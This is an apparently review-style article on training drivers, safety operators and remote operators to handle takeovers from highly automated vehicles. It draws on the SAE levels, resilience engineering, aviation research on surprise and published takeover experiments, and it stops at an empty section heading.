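# Preparing people to handle unpredictable situations in highly automated driving, and the weakness of the standards for it

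## Who has to take over from an automated vehicle, and what resilience means

An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for a sustained period. It steers, brakes and accelerates, and it detects and responds to whatever is on the road. Makers design these systems for particular roads, speeds and weather. Outside those conditions, or when something breaks, most of them still depend on a person, who may be behind the wheel or in a remote office. The situations this person has to handle are often ones nobody has rehearsed, and driving schools and licensing authorities have no common standard for preparing people for them.

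The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can move between levels in a single trip. It defines each level by the role the human is meant to have, regardless of what the human actually does. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even if she neglects it by not watching the road. SAE International says the document is a taxonomy and not a safety standard, so a level describes the driver's intended role but is not evidence that people can perform it.

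### One motorway trip at three levels

During a half-hour motorway drive, a car is travelling in the left-hand lane, which a contractor has closed ahead for resurfacing. Cones narrow the lane over a few hundred metres until it ends, and yellow lines replace the white ones.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At roadworks, for example, the system may keep following the old white lines towards the cones without warning, and the driver has to anticipate this and correct it. Her correction is not strictly a takeover, because under SAE's definition she has been the driver all along.

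At Level 3 the driver may look away and read messages, but only within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. UN Regulation 157 covers one kind of Level 3 system, the Automated Lane Keeping System, which requires a road with controlled access and a physical separation between opposing streams of traffic. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, lists roadworks, tunnels, merges, poor weather and darkness as outside the domain. When the car approaches roadworks, the system therefore issues a takeover request, which UN rules call a transition demand, to tell the human to resume driving. In the experimental car that Bazilinskyy and colleagues used in the Netherlands, an orange screen with a sound meant a non-urgent request and a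 red screen with a sound meant an urgent one. This scheme was loosely modelled on the Level 3 systems of Mercedes-Benz and BMW.

If the driver takes the wheel and merges right, the trip continues. SAE International (2016), in an edition it has since replaced, gave a similar example in which a Level 3 feature for traffic jams reaches a crash scene and the human steers around it without stopping. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe state, typically by stopping it. Where it stops matters. The original UN rule limited these systems to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment permits up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that the car can leave a fast lane before it stops.

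At Level 4, nobody has to respond. If the roadworks lie within the design domain, the system drives through them. Otherwise, it reaches a safe state on its own. SAE's 2016 example was a driverless vehicle in a city centre that has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. A vehicle parked in a coned-off motorway lane still needs someone to get it moving again, and the occupant of a Level 4 car with a steering wheel may take over once the car has left its design domain.

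Much European research uses "highly automated driving" for Level 3 alone, while a wider sense includes Level 4 services that keep people on call. Level 3 is scarce in 2026. The Greek business site newmoney reported in *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2* that Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the first two makers to win European approval for Level 3, have suspended its development for now, citing cost and weak demand. A Capgemini executive told the site that Level 3 had been postponed, realistically until towards the end of the decade, rather than abandoned.

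### Four people who may have to act

The supervising driver at Level 2 is by far the most common of the people who back up automation. In China, Level 2 systems had reached a penetration rate of 70.5 per cent in passenger vehicles, according to ministry data from July 2026 in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The driver must continuously watch both the road and the system, and catch silent failures, which are automation errors that come with no warning. Some drivers misunderstand this role. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse.

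Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces SAE's list of a Level 3 driver's duties. Before she engages the system, she must judge whether engaging it is appropriate. After that, she must stay receptive to a takeover request and respond in time. She must also respond to evident failures of the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, whether or not a message appears. Once she has control, she decides whether to drive on or stop the car somewhere safe. Being receptive is less demanding than being watchful, so she may watch a film but not sleep.

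People may not use that freedom. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors, who train Dutch driving examiners, in real traffic jams in a Wizard-of-Oz car, which appears to drive itself but is controlled by a hidden human. The assessors mostly kept monitoring the traffic, so much so that the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 blurred. But they were experts on short drives, and they had been asked to describe aloud what they saw and thought, which would keep most people watching the road. A commuter who has used the system for a few months may behave quite differently.

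The safety operator is a person paid to ride in a test or early-service vehicle and intervene when the system errs. Bloomfield and colleagues call this person the last layer of defence, behind any safety layers built into the vehicle. The company may be aiming at Level 4, but during testing its operator has to watch the road much as a Level 2 driver does. Unlike private motorists, safety operators have an employer who can select them, train them, limit their shifts and dismiss those who look at their phones.

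Remote operators work outside the vehicle, and SAE distinguishes two kinds of remote operation, as Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021) explains. In remote assistance, the operator gives the system information or advice, for instance that the vehicle may cross a solid line to get past cones, and the system still does the driving. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes from a distance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, published voluntary guidance on training remote assistants in August 2026, and AVSC (2026) places their work at Levels 4 and 5. A remote assistant often has more time than a driver, because a Level 4 vehicle should be able to wait safely for an answer. But she has less information, because she was not following the trip, cannot feel the vehicle move, and has to work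 out the problem from camera images.

### Ten seconds, in metres

The most important factor for a Level 3 driver is the time budget, which runs from a takeover request, or the first sign of a failure, to the moment when a crash can no longer be avoided. Bloomfield and colleagues instead count up to the impending crash itself, and report from earlier research that a buffer of 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably. If the car holds its speed, the distance it covers in metres is its speed in km/h divided by 3.6, multiplied by the time in seconds.

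| Speed | Each second | 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 16.7 m | 133 m | 167 m | 250 m |
| 130 km/h | 36.1 m | 289 m | 361 m | 542 m |

If the request comes 10 seconds before the first solid barrier of the roadworks, a driver at 130 km/h has 361 m in which to look up, find the cones and see which lane they close. She also has to judge the speed of the lorries on her right and of any traffic behind, then choose between moving into a gap and braking to wait for one. She may have to put down a phone or a sandwich before she can take the wheel, find the pedals, confirm that the car is now in manual mode, check the mirror, signal and steer. The Dutch assessors' commentaries suggest that she may also need to work out why the system asked her to take over, because the assessors wanted to know this as well as to survey their surroundings at once.

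She can use only part of the 361 m for this. If the right-hand lane is full she must stop, and a car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a. With the barrier T seconds away, she must start braking no later than T − v/2a seconds after the request. Brisk but ordinary braking, at 3 m/s², leaves her 7.2 seconds at 60 km/h and only 4.0 seconds at 130 km/h. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road leaves her 9.0 and 7.7 seconds, after which braking alone can no longer prevent the crash. The same ten-second warning therefore gives her less time before she must brake at the higher speed, even though it covers more than twice the distance.

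Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers' visual attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving, longer than the comfortable 8 to 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 542 m in 15 seconds, which would put it 181 m beyond the barrier. Both results can be true, because a driver may well regain control of the car before having a full picture of the traffic.

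### Three kinds of unpredictable event

Unpredictable situations include ordinary ones such as roadworks, and different kinds call for different preparation. *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (Pruchnicki, Key and Rao, 2019), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the safety researcher Ron Westrum's division of threats into regular, irregular and unexampled. Regular threats occur often enough for people to have a planned response. Irregular threats are one-off events that are hard to predict but can be planned for to some extent. Unexampled threats are so far outside collective experience that predicting or planning for them is almost impossible.

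A regular threat on the road can still be hard for a driver to handle if it comes at a bad moment. Every driver knows what to do at a lane closure, but the request to take over may come while she is turned round to hand a child a drink, with a lorry alongside. Such an event is *expected but badly timed*. She knows the right response but may not be able to carry it out soon enough, so practising the physical and visual routine of taking over should help.

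A wrong-way driver coming towards her through the roadworks is a *known but rare* situation. Road authorities have advice for it and a simulator can reproduce it, but most people will never meet one. Training can give them a response they would otherwise lack, provided that the syllabus covers the case and they remember it years later.

An event *not foreseen by anyone* is harder to illustrate, because whoever writes down an example has to some extent foreseen it. One example might be a contractor's tank that bursts and spills white road paint in a long smear across the lanes. The cars ahead follow the smear as if it were a lane marking, and it leads to the excavation. No instructor has a drill for that. The driver has to see that the cars ahead, normally a good guide, are wrong, and not follow them. A trainer can imitate this kind of event only by keeping the scenario secret from the trainee,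 and the trainer will still have foreseen it.

### Resilience, and what it is not

The paint spill demands resilience, the capacity to keep or regain safe performance when events go beyond what was planned or practised. Hoffman and Hancock's *Measuring Resilience* (2017), as quoted in *Resilience Engineering on the road*, defines it as a "systemic capacity to change" in circumstances that "push the system beyond the boundaries of its competence envelope". Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, defines it more broadly as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so keep up its required operations in both expected and unexpected conditions. The narrower definition is more useful for training because, under the broad one, any competent takeover counts as resilience, and a course could claim to teach it by having drivers practise the same lane closure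 twenty times.

A driver shows routine skill when she merges at the cones as she has done on many mornings. If a gust pushes the car sideways and she holds her lane, she shows robustness, which Pruchnicki and colleagues describe as working within normal boundaries under disturbance. She shows adaptivity if she finds the merge blocked, slows, lets two lorries pass and pulls in behind them, because this solution is new but still follows the ordinary rules of motorway driving. She needs resilience when those rules no longer work. If a road worker waves her through a break in the central barrier and onto the opposite carriageway, against the markings and the navigation system, she must give up her normal way of driving and switch to another that is also safe.

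Hoffman and Hancock wrote about the resilience of systems, as does most of the literature. Pruchnicki and colleagues found that this literature dealt almost entirely with teams and organisations, though they judged many of the concepts usable for a single pilot. *Resilience Engineering on the road*, a study of cars overtaking cyclists, also takes the system view, mapping the driver, vehicle, cyclist and road infrastructure as parts of one system. It looks for remedies in equipment, organisation and procedures as well as in training. On this view, the system can cope even when a driver responds badly, for instance if the following lorry brakes or a crash cushion absorbs the impact. A low crash rate at a set of roadworks is therefore weak evidence of how resilient any one driver is.

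Researchers still have no settled way to measure resilience in one person. Hoffman and Hancock proposed a method for comparing resilience across systems, but said it needed further development and validation. Two years later, Pruchnicki and colleagues judged the question of measurement largely unresolved. Researchers have suggested measuring response time because they hypothesize that resilient responses are quicker and more appropriate, but a measure of speed alone would give a high score to a driver who immediately swerves into an occupied lane. Critics cited in the review also argue that nobody has proved that a lack of resilience causes accidents, and that much of the writing on resilience was never peer reviewed.

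The field does offer Hollnagel's list of four abilities, which breaks resilience into things a person might practise. *Monitoring* means looking for what is or could soon become a threat. Pruchnicki and colleagues find this difficult because a person has to pick out the few signs that matter from a noisy background. *Anticipating* means looking further ahead, such as considering what the brake lights on the crest might mean for the next kilometre. *Responding* requires a person to detect the threat, identify it and judge how serious it is before adjusting what she does. Hollnagel treats *learning* as the basis of the other three, since a driver uses what earlier trips have taught her to anticipate.

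The supervising driver and the safety operator have to monitor and anticipate all the time. The Level 3 driver is allowed to stop doing both, yet the design still relies on her to respond. The system monitors in the meantime, but a red screen and a sound convey almost nothing of what it detected, so she has to start responding to the roadworks before she has had any chance to anticipate them.

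## Why automation leaves people the cases they are least prepared for

Engineers faced this difficulty in industrial plants decades before carmakers did. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The more advanced the system, she wrote, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". The "classic" approach, as she called it, leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. As the control system improves, it takes over more of the ordinary work, leaving the operator mostly to watch it and step in when it fails.

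Applied to driving, the argument needs several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### The premises and their support

By SAE's definition, a Level 3 system hands the driver whatever lies outside its design domain, so this premise of Bainbridge's argument needs no experiment. But a case that is hard for the system may be easy for a person. A police officer waving traffic through a red light might be too hard for the software but easy for a driver. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research that calls some crashes of automated vehicles "uncanny", because any reasonably attentive, sober driver would have avoided them. If such crashes are typical, people often handle these cases badly because of the state they are in after a period of automated driving, not because the cases are hard. Bainbridge's argument then depends on its premises about that state.

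The decline of vigilance is the best supported of these premises. People are poor at watching continuously for something that seldom happens. Bloomfield and colleagues state this as guidance and give no data, but it fits a long line of research on automation bias, in which people do a task worse with an automated aid than without one. Researchers first studied this bias in aviation monitoring and have since documented it in many other fields, including automated driving. A driver may miss an obstacle because the car gave no alert, even though she would have seen it in an ordinary car. The premise matters most for Level 2 drivers and safety operators.

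A Level 3 driver loses situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The on-road finding that drivers' visual attention took at least 15 seconds to return to normal supports this for drivers who have looked away. How much drivers lose while still facing the road is harder to establish, because a camera can record where they look but not what they understand.

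The loss of manual skill through disuse has some support in aviation. Landman's doctoral thesis from Delft, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (2019), cites a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann which found that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine motor skills. The claim that private motorists lose skill in the same way is largely an inference. Someone whose car drives itself only on motorways still steers through town every day, so she should keep her basic control of the car. She is more likely to lose skills particular to fast roads, such as judging a gap between lorries at 110 km/h. Most drivers have never had much practice at emergency swerves, so they have little skill at them to lose.

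Bloomfield and colleagues add that drivers cannot see how the software works, so they generalise from a few interactions and may credit it with abilities it lacks. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a person who rents or borrows a less capable car may keep leaving tasks to it out of habit, a risk they say the literature has largely neglected.

### The errors that remain

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the errors themselves also change, using the safety operator as their example. When she intervenes, she in effect reports a fault, and engineers correct it. The faults that people notice easily therefore disappear, and over time those that remain tend to be ones that operators are less able to detect and deal with. Meanwhile, she has fewer reasons to intervene, so she watches less well, and because real hazards have become rare, she may mistake the signs of one for a false alarm.

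Suppose a test vehicle makes 100 errors in a month. Eighty are obvious, such as drifting over a lane line, and the operator catches 95 per cent of them. Twenty are subtle, such as braking a little late for a merging van, and she catches half, for a total of 86. Engineers then eliminate 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 30 per cent of the subtle ones, so the vehicle makes 22 errors the following month. She catches about 66 per cent of these and misses about seven, compared with 14 before, so the vehicle is safer. Yet a manager who looked only at her overall catch rate would think she had become worse at the job, even though in this example she still catches the same share of each kind of error.

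The selection argument is plausible, but the guidance gives no data for it, and several things could weaken the effect. Engineers also find faults in recorded sensor data and in simulation, which does not depend on what an operator can see. A subtle fault that causes a crash will get urgent attention. New software can introduce new errors, some of them obvious. The effect should be strongest where operator interventions are the main source of fault reports. A company could test for it by replaying its recordings and calculating what share of errors its operators caught under each software version.

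### One novel case in a hundred years

As automation improves, difficult cases also become rare for any one driver. If we again assume that a driver has five unplanned takeovers a year, and that one in fifty is novel, meaning that she has neither met nor trained for anything like it, she will face 5 × 1/50 = 0.1 novel cases a year, or one every ten years.

| Assumed system | Takeovers per driver per year | Share that are novel | Novel cases per driver | Novel cases per million drivers per year |
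| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5 | 1 in 50 | one in 10 years | 100,000 |
| Ten times better in every respect | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | one in 100 years | 10,000 |
| Ten times fewer takeovers, same number of novel cases | 0.5 | 1 in 5 | one in 10 years | 100,000 |

If the system becomes ten times better, a driver can expect one novel case in a hundred years, but a million drivers will still meet 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. If the cases arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a given driver meets at least one in fifty years of driving is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. That is too rare for her to learn from experience. She also goes from an ordinary takeover every ten weeks or so to one every two years, so even routine takeovers become unfamiliar.

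The last row of the table shows the extreme case of the selection argument, in which engineers remove only familiar problems. Takeovers are as rare as in the row above, but one in five is novel. Real systems probably fall between these two rows.

These figures don't predict crashes, because many novel cases may be harmless. The starting figure of five is also a guess. Grabbe (2024), in *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, cites an analysis of Californian test vehicles from 2014 to 2017. The analysis counted 5,328 disengagements, in which a driver took over, in about 1.1 million miles, or one every 210 miles. Those vehicles were early prototypes, so the rate is a poor guide to a car on sale in 2026.

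### A frame that no longer fits

The most detailed account of how drivers may respond to a novel case comes from aviation. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier theories of surprise, startle and stress into a single model of how pilots respond to the unexpected. The model's central concept is the frame, the understanding of a situation that directs a person's attention and action. People build frames from experience, and a good one lets them act quickly with little effort.

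In the earlier example of the spilled white paint, a Level 2 driver approaches the roadworks with the frame "the car and the traffic ahead are following the lane". The frame grows stronger as long as what she sees fits it. Then a yellow line passes under the car at an odd angle. In the model, she feels surprise only if this mismatch crosses a threshold. A faint sign of something she thinks unlikely may not cross it, so she can look straight at the line without recognising its significance.

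If she does notice the mismatch, she is surprised and has to work out the cause. She may decide that she misread the line and keep her frame. She may keep it but add a detail, such as that the contractor has painted a temporary lane. Or she may replace it with "we are all following a spill", a step Landman and colleagues call reframing. People tend to avoid reframing, so the model includes another threshold before it.

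Stress makes reframing harder. Surprise can itself be stressful, because the demands on the driver rise suddenly just as she realises she does not understand what is happening. A loud alarm or a sudden lurch may also startle her. Startle is a fast defensive reaction to a threat and can occur with or without surprise. Under stress, people attend to whatever is most conspicuous, hold less in working memory and prefer familiar, simple solutions. To reframe the situation, however, the driver has to ignore the alarm, relate several clues to one another and consider an explanation she has never used. If she gives up the old frame without finding a new one, she can only react to one thing after another.

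An alert person can therefore keep a wrong frame, because the frame affects how she reads the evidence that should correct it. Landman describes the loss of Flash Airlines Flight 604 in 2004, whose captain had begun a long left turn during which the aircraft slowly rolled to the right. When the first officer told him this, he sounded surprised and seemed to accept it, but then steered further right. Landman thinks he was still interpreting his instruments through the frame of a left turn, though some of the investigating parties have not ruled out other causes. Near Brisbane in 2013, the crew of a Boeing 737 noticed promptly that their aircraft was banking left but blamed the autopilot, which they had already disconnected. They took 80 seconds to realise the mistake, during which a car at 130 km/h would travel 2.9 km.

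Landman and colleagues picked these incidents to illustrate different parts of the model, so the incidents do not test it. Landman's thesis includes a test in which she misled participants, in a simulator and again in a real aircraft, about which way the aircraft was banking and then asked them to level the wings. Some misread the artificial horizon and steered the wrong way, too quickly for the error to have come from feeling overwhelmed. This supports the claim that a frame can distort perception without panic.

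The evidence that surprise also uses up mental capacity is weaker. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight simulated scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and shifting cargo, while doing a secondary task with spoken numbers. Pilots who reported more startle processed the numbers more slowly. The researchers had predicted the same for surprise but found no significant association. Surprise may still cause trouble with reframing, because a pilot can keep up with spoken numbers and still misunderstand the aircraft. The startle finding suggests that designers should be careful about startling people with a takeover alarm.

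Nobody has shown that the whole sequence applies to motorists. It probably does in outline, because the underlying theories concern people in general, but a driver has far less time than most pilots and may crash before starting to look for an explanation. Evidence from outside transport also hints that attention alone is a poor defence. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a case study in health informatics in which operators remained prone to automation-induced errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology. A camera that only checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road would not detect this problem.

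### Two analyses of overtaking

Other road users can make up for a driver's mistake, so two groups of researchers have analysed overtaking as a whole manoeuvre instead of one person's reactions.

*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) compares a human driver with a possible automated system on a rural road. It uses Hollnagel's method, which describes a system by its functions, such as judging the gap to oncoming traffic. Each function's output becomes an input, a precondition, a resource, a control or a time limit for other functions. The analyst records how each output can vary, such as by being late or imprecise, and traces whether later functions amplify or dampen the variation. A slightly late mirror check and a slight overestimate of the gap are both normal, but together they may cause a crash. Hollnagel calls this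 combined effect functional resonance.

The Munich researchers built their model from documents, from observations and interviews in a driving simulator, and from structured interviews with drivers and automation experts. A focus group of peers then checked the model. The researchers concluded that developers should currently aim for adaptive automation, in which the human and the system collaborate, rather than full automation.

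That is a reasoned design judgement, not a measurement of safety. *Interaction between drivers and automated vehicles*, a short account of the study, mentions that people in the simulator could not signal or look over their shoulder, both of which matter a good deal in overtaking. The automated half of the comparison relied on experts' expectations of a potential system. The method also has weaknesses. *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, a later study of the same scenario, acknowledged that it lacked formal testing. Grabbe (2023) told a meeting of the method's users that such a model is only partly falsifiable and can be calibrated rather than validated.

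*Resilience Engineering on the road*, a quantitative study from Southampton, broke down an ordinary overtake of a cyclist into 66 tasks with the help of safety professionals. The researchers charted who or what performed each task, how it could go wrong, and whether any later step, by anyone, could correct the error. For example, if a driver fails to see the cyclist, the cyclist may hear the car and keep well to the side. The researchers then repeated the analysis for a Level 3 car.

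| Where the failure arises | Possible failures, manual | Possible failures, automated | Irrecoverable, manual | Irrecoverable, automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Road | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Published total | 44 | 58 | 12 | 7 |

The automated overtake has more possible failures but fewer that nobody can correct. (The entries in the last column add up to eight, one more than the published total.) The researchers take this as a sign that automation can make the system more resilient. But their automated version also had a clearly separated cycle lane and vehicles that exchange data by radio, so the improvement is not due to automation alone. They also assumed that the automation was fully functioning when they judged how likely each failure was, which leaves out the situation in which a driver is most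 needed.

The analysis covers one common manoeuvre on a straight road, and its counts depend on the analysts' judgement. Still, the shift in failures from driver to vehicle matters for training. In the manual version, nine of the irrecoverable failures were the driver's, so better driving might have prevented them. In the automated version, seven are the vehicle's, and training the driver to respond to them would not help, because the researchers classify them as failures that no later driver action can correct. The researchers recommend standardised training for people who still have a part in the driving, but their analysis did not test any.

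### Designing the human out

Grabbe and colleagues reject the crude argument for removing the driver altogether, which is that human error causes about 90 per cent of crashes, so automation would prevent about 90 per cent of them. They consider it an example of the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take a person's place in a system and leave everything else unchanged. Crash statistics include the crashes drivers caused but not the ones they prevented, for instance by braking for someone else's mistake. An automated system would have to prevent those crashes too, and would add errors of its own.

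A better version of the argument follows from Bainbridge's own premises, without crash statistics. Someone who has been reading for half an hour is a poor choice to solve an unfamiliar problem in ten seconds, so engineers should aim for Level 4. This is convincing for urgent takeovers, where training looks like second best. But a Level 4 system can stop safely only if it detects that something is wrong, and mistaking spilled paint for a lane marking would not trigger a stop.

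Level 4 also moves the human operator out of the car. Grabbe notes that Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix and San Francisco have no safety driver, but staff monitor them and can intervene remotely. This could be an advantage. If a fleet produced the 10,000 novel cases a year from the earlier example and 500 remote operators shared them, each would handle 20 a year and could become good at it, whereas a private driver would average one a century. The operators would still need training, but a company can train 500 employees far more thoroughly than any licensing authority can train a million motorists.

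Drivers of the Level 2 cars already on the road must supervise them for as long as the cars last, even if later cars are designed to do without a human. The available remedies are training and better design of the existing systems, and neither is certain to help. Bainbridge described how automation can worsen the problem it is meant to solve, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the same idea to training, procedures and design. Landman and colleagues warn that people who practise only a few situations may, under stress, apply what they learned where it doesn't fit. The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast when it was stalling at high altitude. According to Landman's summary of the accident report, one possible reason was that pilots knew the dangers of excessive speed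 well but had little training in high-altitude stalls.

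## Takeover experiments: how drivers respond when control returns to them

If Bainbridge is right, people will struggle with whatever automation leaves to them. Takeover experiments measure how much drivers struggle, mostly in simulators, where researchers can stage a near-crash without endangering anyone. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject from 2010 onwards. It found no takeover time that holds for all drivers and situations, and no agreed measure of a good takeover. This complicates training, because instructors have to know what a good takeover is before they can teach one.

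### The usual design

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment. Fifty-seven drivers practised in a simulator at Delft, then each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h speed limit.

Each session began with 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, while the driver did a memory task. She watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it matched a position she had to remember. The car then issued a takeover request, with three beeps and a text alert, seven seconds before it would have hit a crash scene ahead. The driver pressed a button to switch to manual control, changed lanes to get past the crash and handed control back to the car. The nine sessions combined three levels of difficulty in the memory task with three levels of traffic, from an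 empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

The researchers recorded when the driver pressed the button, first looked at the road, and first deliberately steered or braked. They judged the quality of the takeover by how close she came to a collision and how sharply she steered, accelerated and braked. After each takeover, she rated the risk and her own performance, and reported whether she had had enough time.

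Experimenters differ on when takeover time ends. An international technical report defines it as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, which some researchers take to mean the moment a hand returns to the wheel. In their review, Liang and colleagues instead measure to the first conscious input, typically when the steering wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent. Times measured in these two ways are not comparable.

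### How long drivers take

The usual baseline is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. As the review reports it, the average takeover time across 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. (Across 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' real vehicles, the average was only 1.14 seconds.)

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. In one experiment in the review, by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with a seven-second budget and no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, where the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds. If we assume a log-normal distribution, which is common for skewed data, one driver in twenty would need at least 5.7 seconds in dense traffic. One in a hundred would need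 at least 7.1 seconds and would reach the obstacle before making any deliberate input.

Seven seconds is nevertheless a common choice of time budget. The studies tabulated in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, but the recommendations depend heavily on what each team chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one, so their results don't show that the recommended budget is enough.

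Liang and colleagues therefore favour an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from the tabulated studies, though the buffer figure has the same weakness as the recommendations it is based on. They also hypothesise that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then decline, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, but they have not fitted this curve to data.

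Predicting an individual's takeover time is hard. In the nine-scenario experiment, Liang and colleagues trained statistical models on 466 takeovers to find out which information improved the predictions. They started with each driver's age, experience and driving style, then added measures of situation awareness and of spare capacity, which is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task. Situation awareness helped predict the quick reactions, reducing the typical error for the button press by 9 per cent. Spare capacity helped more with the first deliberate input, reducing the error by 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for situation awareness.

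Even the best model was typically wrong by 1.1 seconds, a large error when drivers have only seven seconds to respond. A real car would also lack some of the model's inputs, because the researchers asked drivers about their spare capacity after the takeover. A driver who had just handled the takeover badly might well report that the task had been demanding, so the rating may partly reflect the performance it is supposed to explain.

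### Why speed misleads

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Wu and colleagues (2024), also in the review, gave drivers four time budgets at 60 km/h. The last column below shows the time budget minus the average takeover time.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left after first input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
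| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers took over fastest with the three-second warning, but it left them less than a second to do anything useful. Wu and colleagues recommended the 15-second budget. More generally, the review associates tight budgets with fast takeovers, overreactions and poor control.

Takeover times can also miss important differences in how well people drive. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a harder non-driving task did not change how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel but made the takeover much worse. It also cites comparisons in which novices took over as quickly as experienced drivers but drove less well afterwards. A course that trained people to grab the wheel sooner could therefore improve their times without making them safer.

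Measures of takeover quality also have problems. Experimenters often score a takeover by the shortest time to collision, where a longer time means a wider margin. But a driver can lengthen that time by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for her and puts pressure on the driver behind. The review lists 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, so two teams using different indicators can rank the same drivers differently without either making an error.

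### One hard takeover each

Schnebelen and colleagues used a simpler measure, which was whether the driver hit anything. Each of their 118 drivers, aged 20 to 60, faced a single critical takeover in a simulator. The drivers had practised switching the automation on and off twice in undemanding conditions beforehand.

In the test, the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane while the driver read text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved left, revealing a stationary car, and the system issued a takeover request that left the driver eight seconds to respond. Two faster cars were approaching in the left-hand lane, and three seconds after the request the first was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could move left between the two cars, slow down and move left behind them, or brake to a stop.

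Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 collided, mainly with the first fast car. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before moving left behind both cars, and 22 moved left between them.

Slow reactions alone do not easily explain these collisions. By the formula used earlier for the roadworks, a driver at 110 km/h with eight seconds' warning can start emergency braking as late as 6.1 seconds after the request and still stop in time, assuming the simulated car brakes like a real one on a dry road. Most of the drivers who crashed had instead made the wrong decision, steering into a lane that was not clear.

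The researchers gave every participant nine tests of memory, attention, planning and coordination, and looked for the combination of test results and driving history that best predicted a collision. Only two of the individual measures differed between the successful and unsuccessful drivers, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

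The best combination used five measures. Better spatial memory, tested by having people reproduce a sequence of squares on a grid, raised the odds of success by 56 per cent for each standard deviation. Better hand-eye coordination raised them by 42 per cent and higher annual mileage by about 24 per cent. Age and years since passing the driving test were not selected for the model.

The other two measures tested inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions or cancel an action already under way. Drivers who did better on them were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers had concentrated so well on the reading that they found it hard to stop. That is plausible, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not track anyone's eyes.

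The model classified 71 per cent of drivers correctly, whereas predicting success for everyone would have been right 56 per cent of the time. It identified only 30 of the 50 drivers who crashed. The researchers also chose it from 32,767 combinations of measures using the same 113 people they tested it on, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy. It beat versions with scrambled data, but the researchers scrambled only the five chosen measures and did not repeat the search for the best combination. The memory result deserves some confidence because an earlier study also linked working memory to steadier takeovers. A licensing authority could not use these tests to decide who may drive a Level 3 car.

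### The hazard and the distraction

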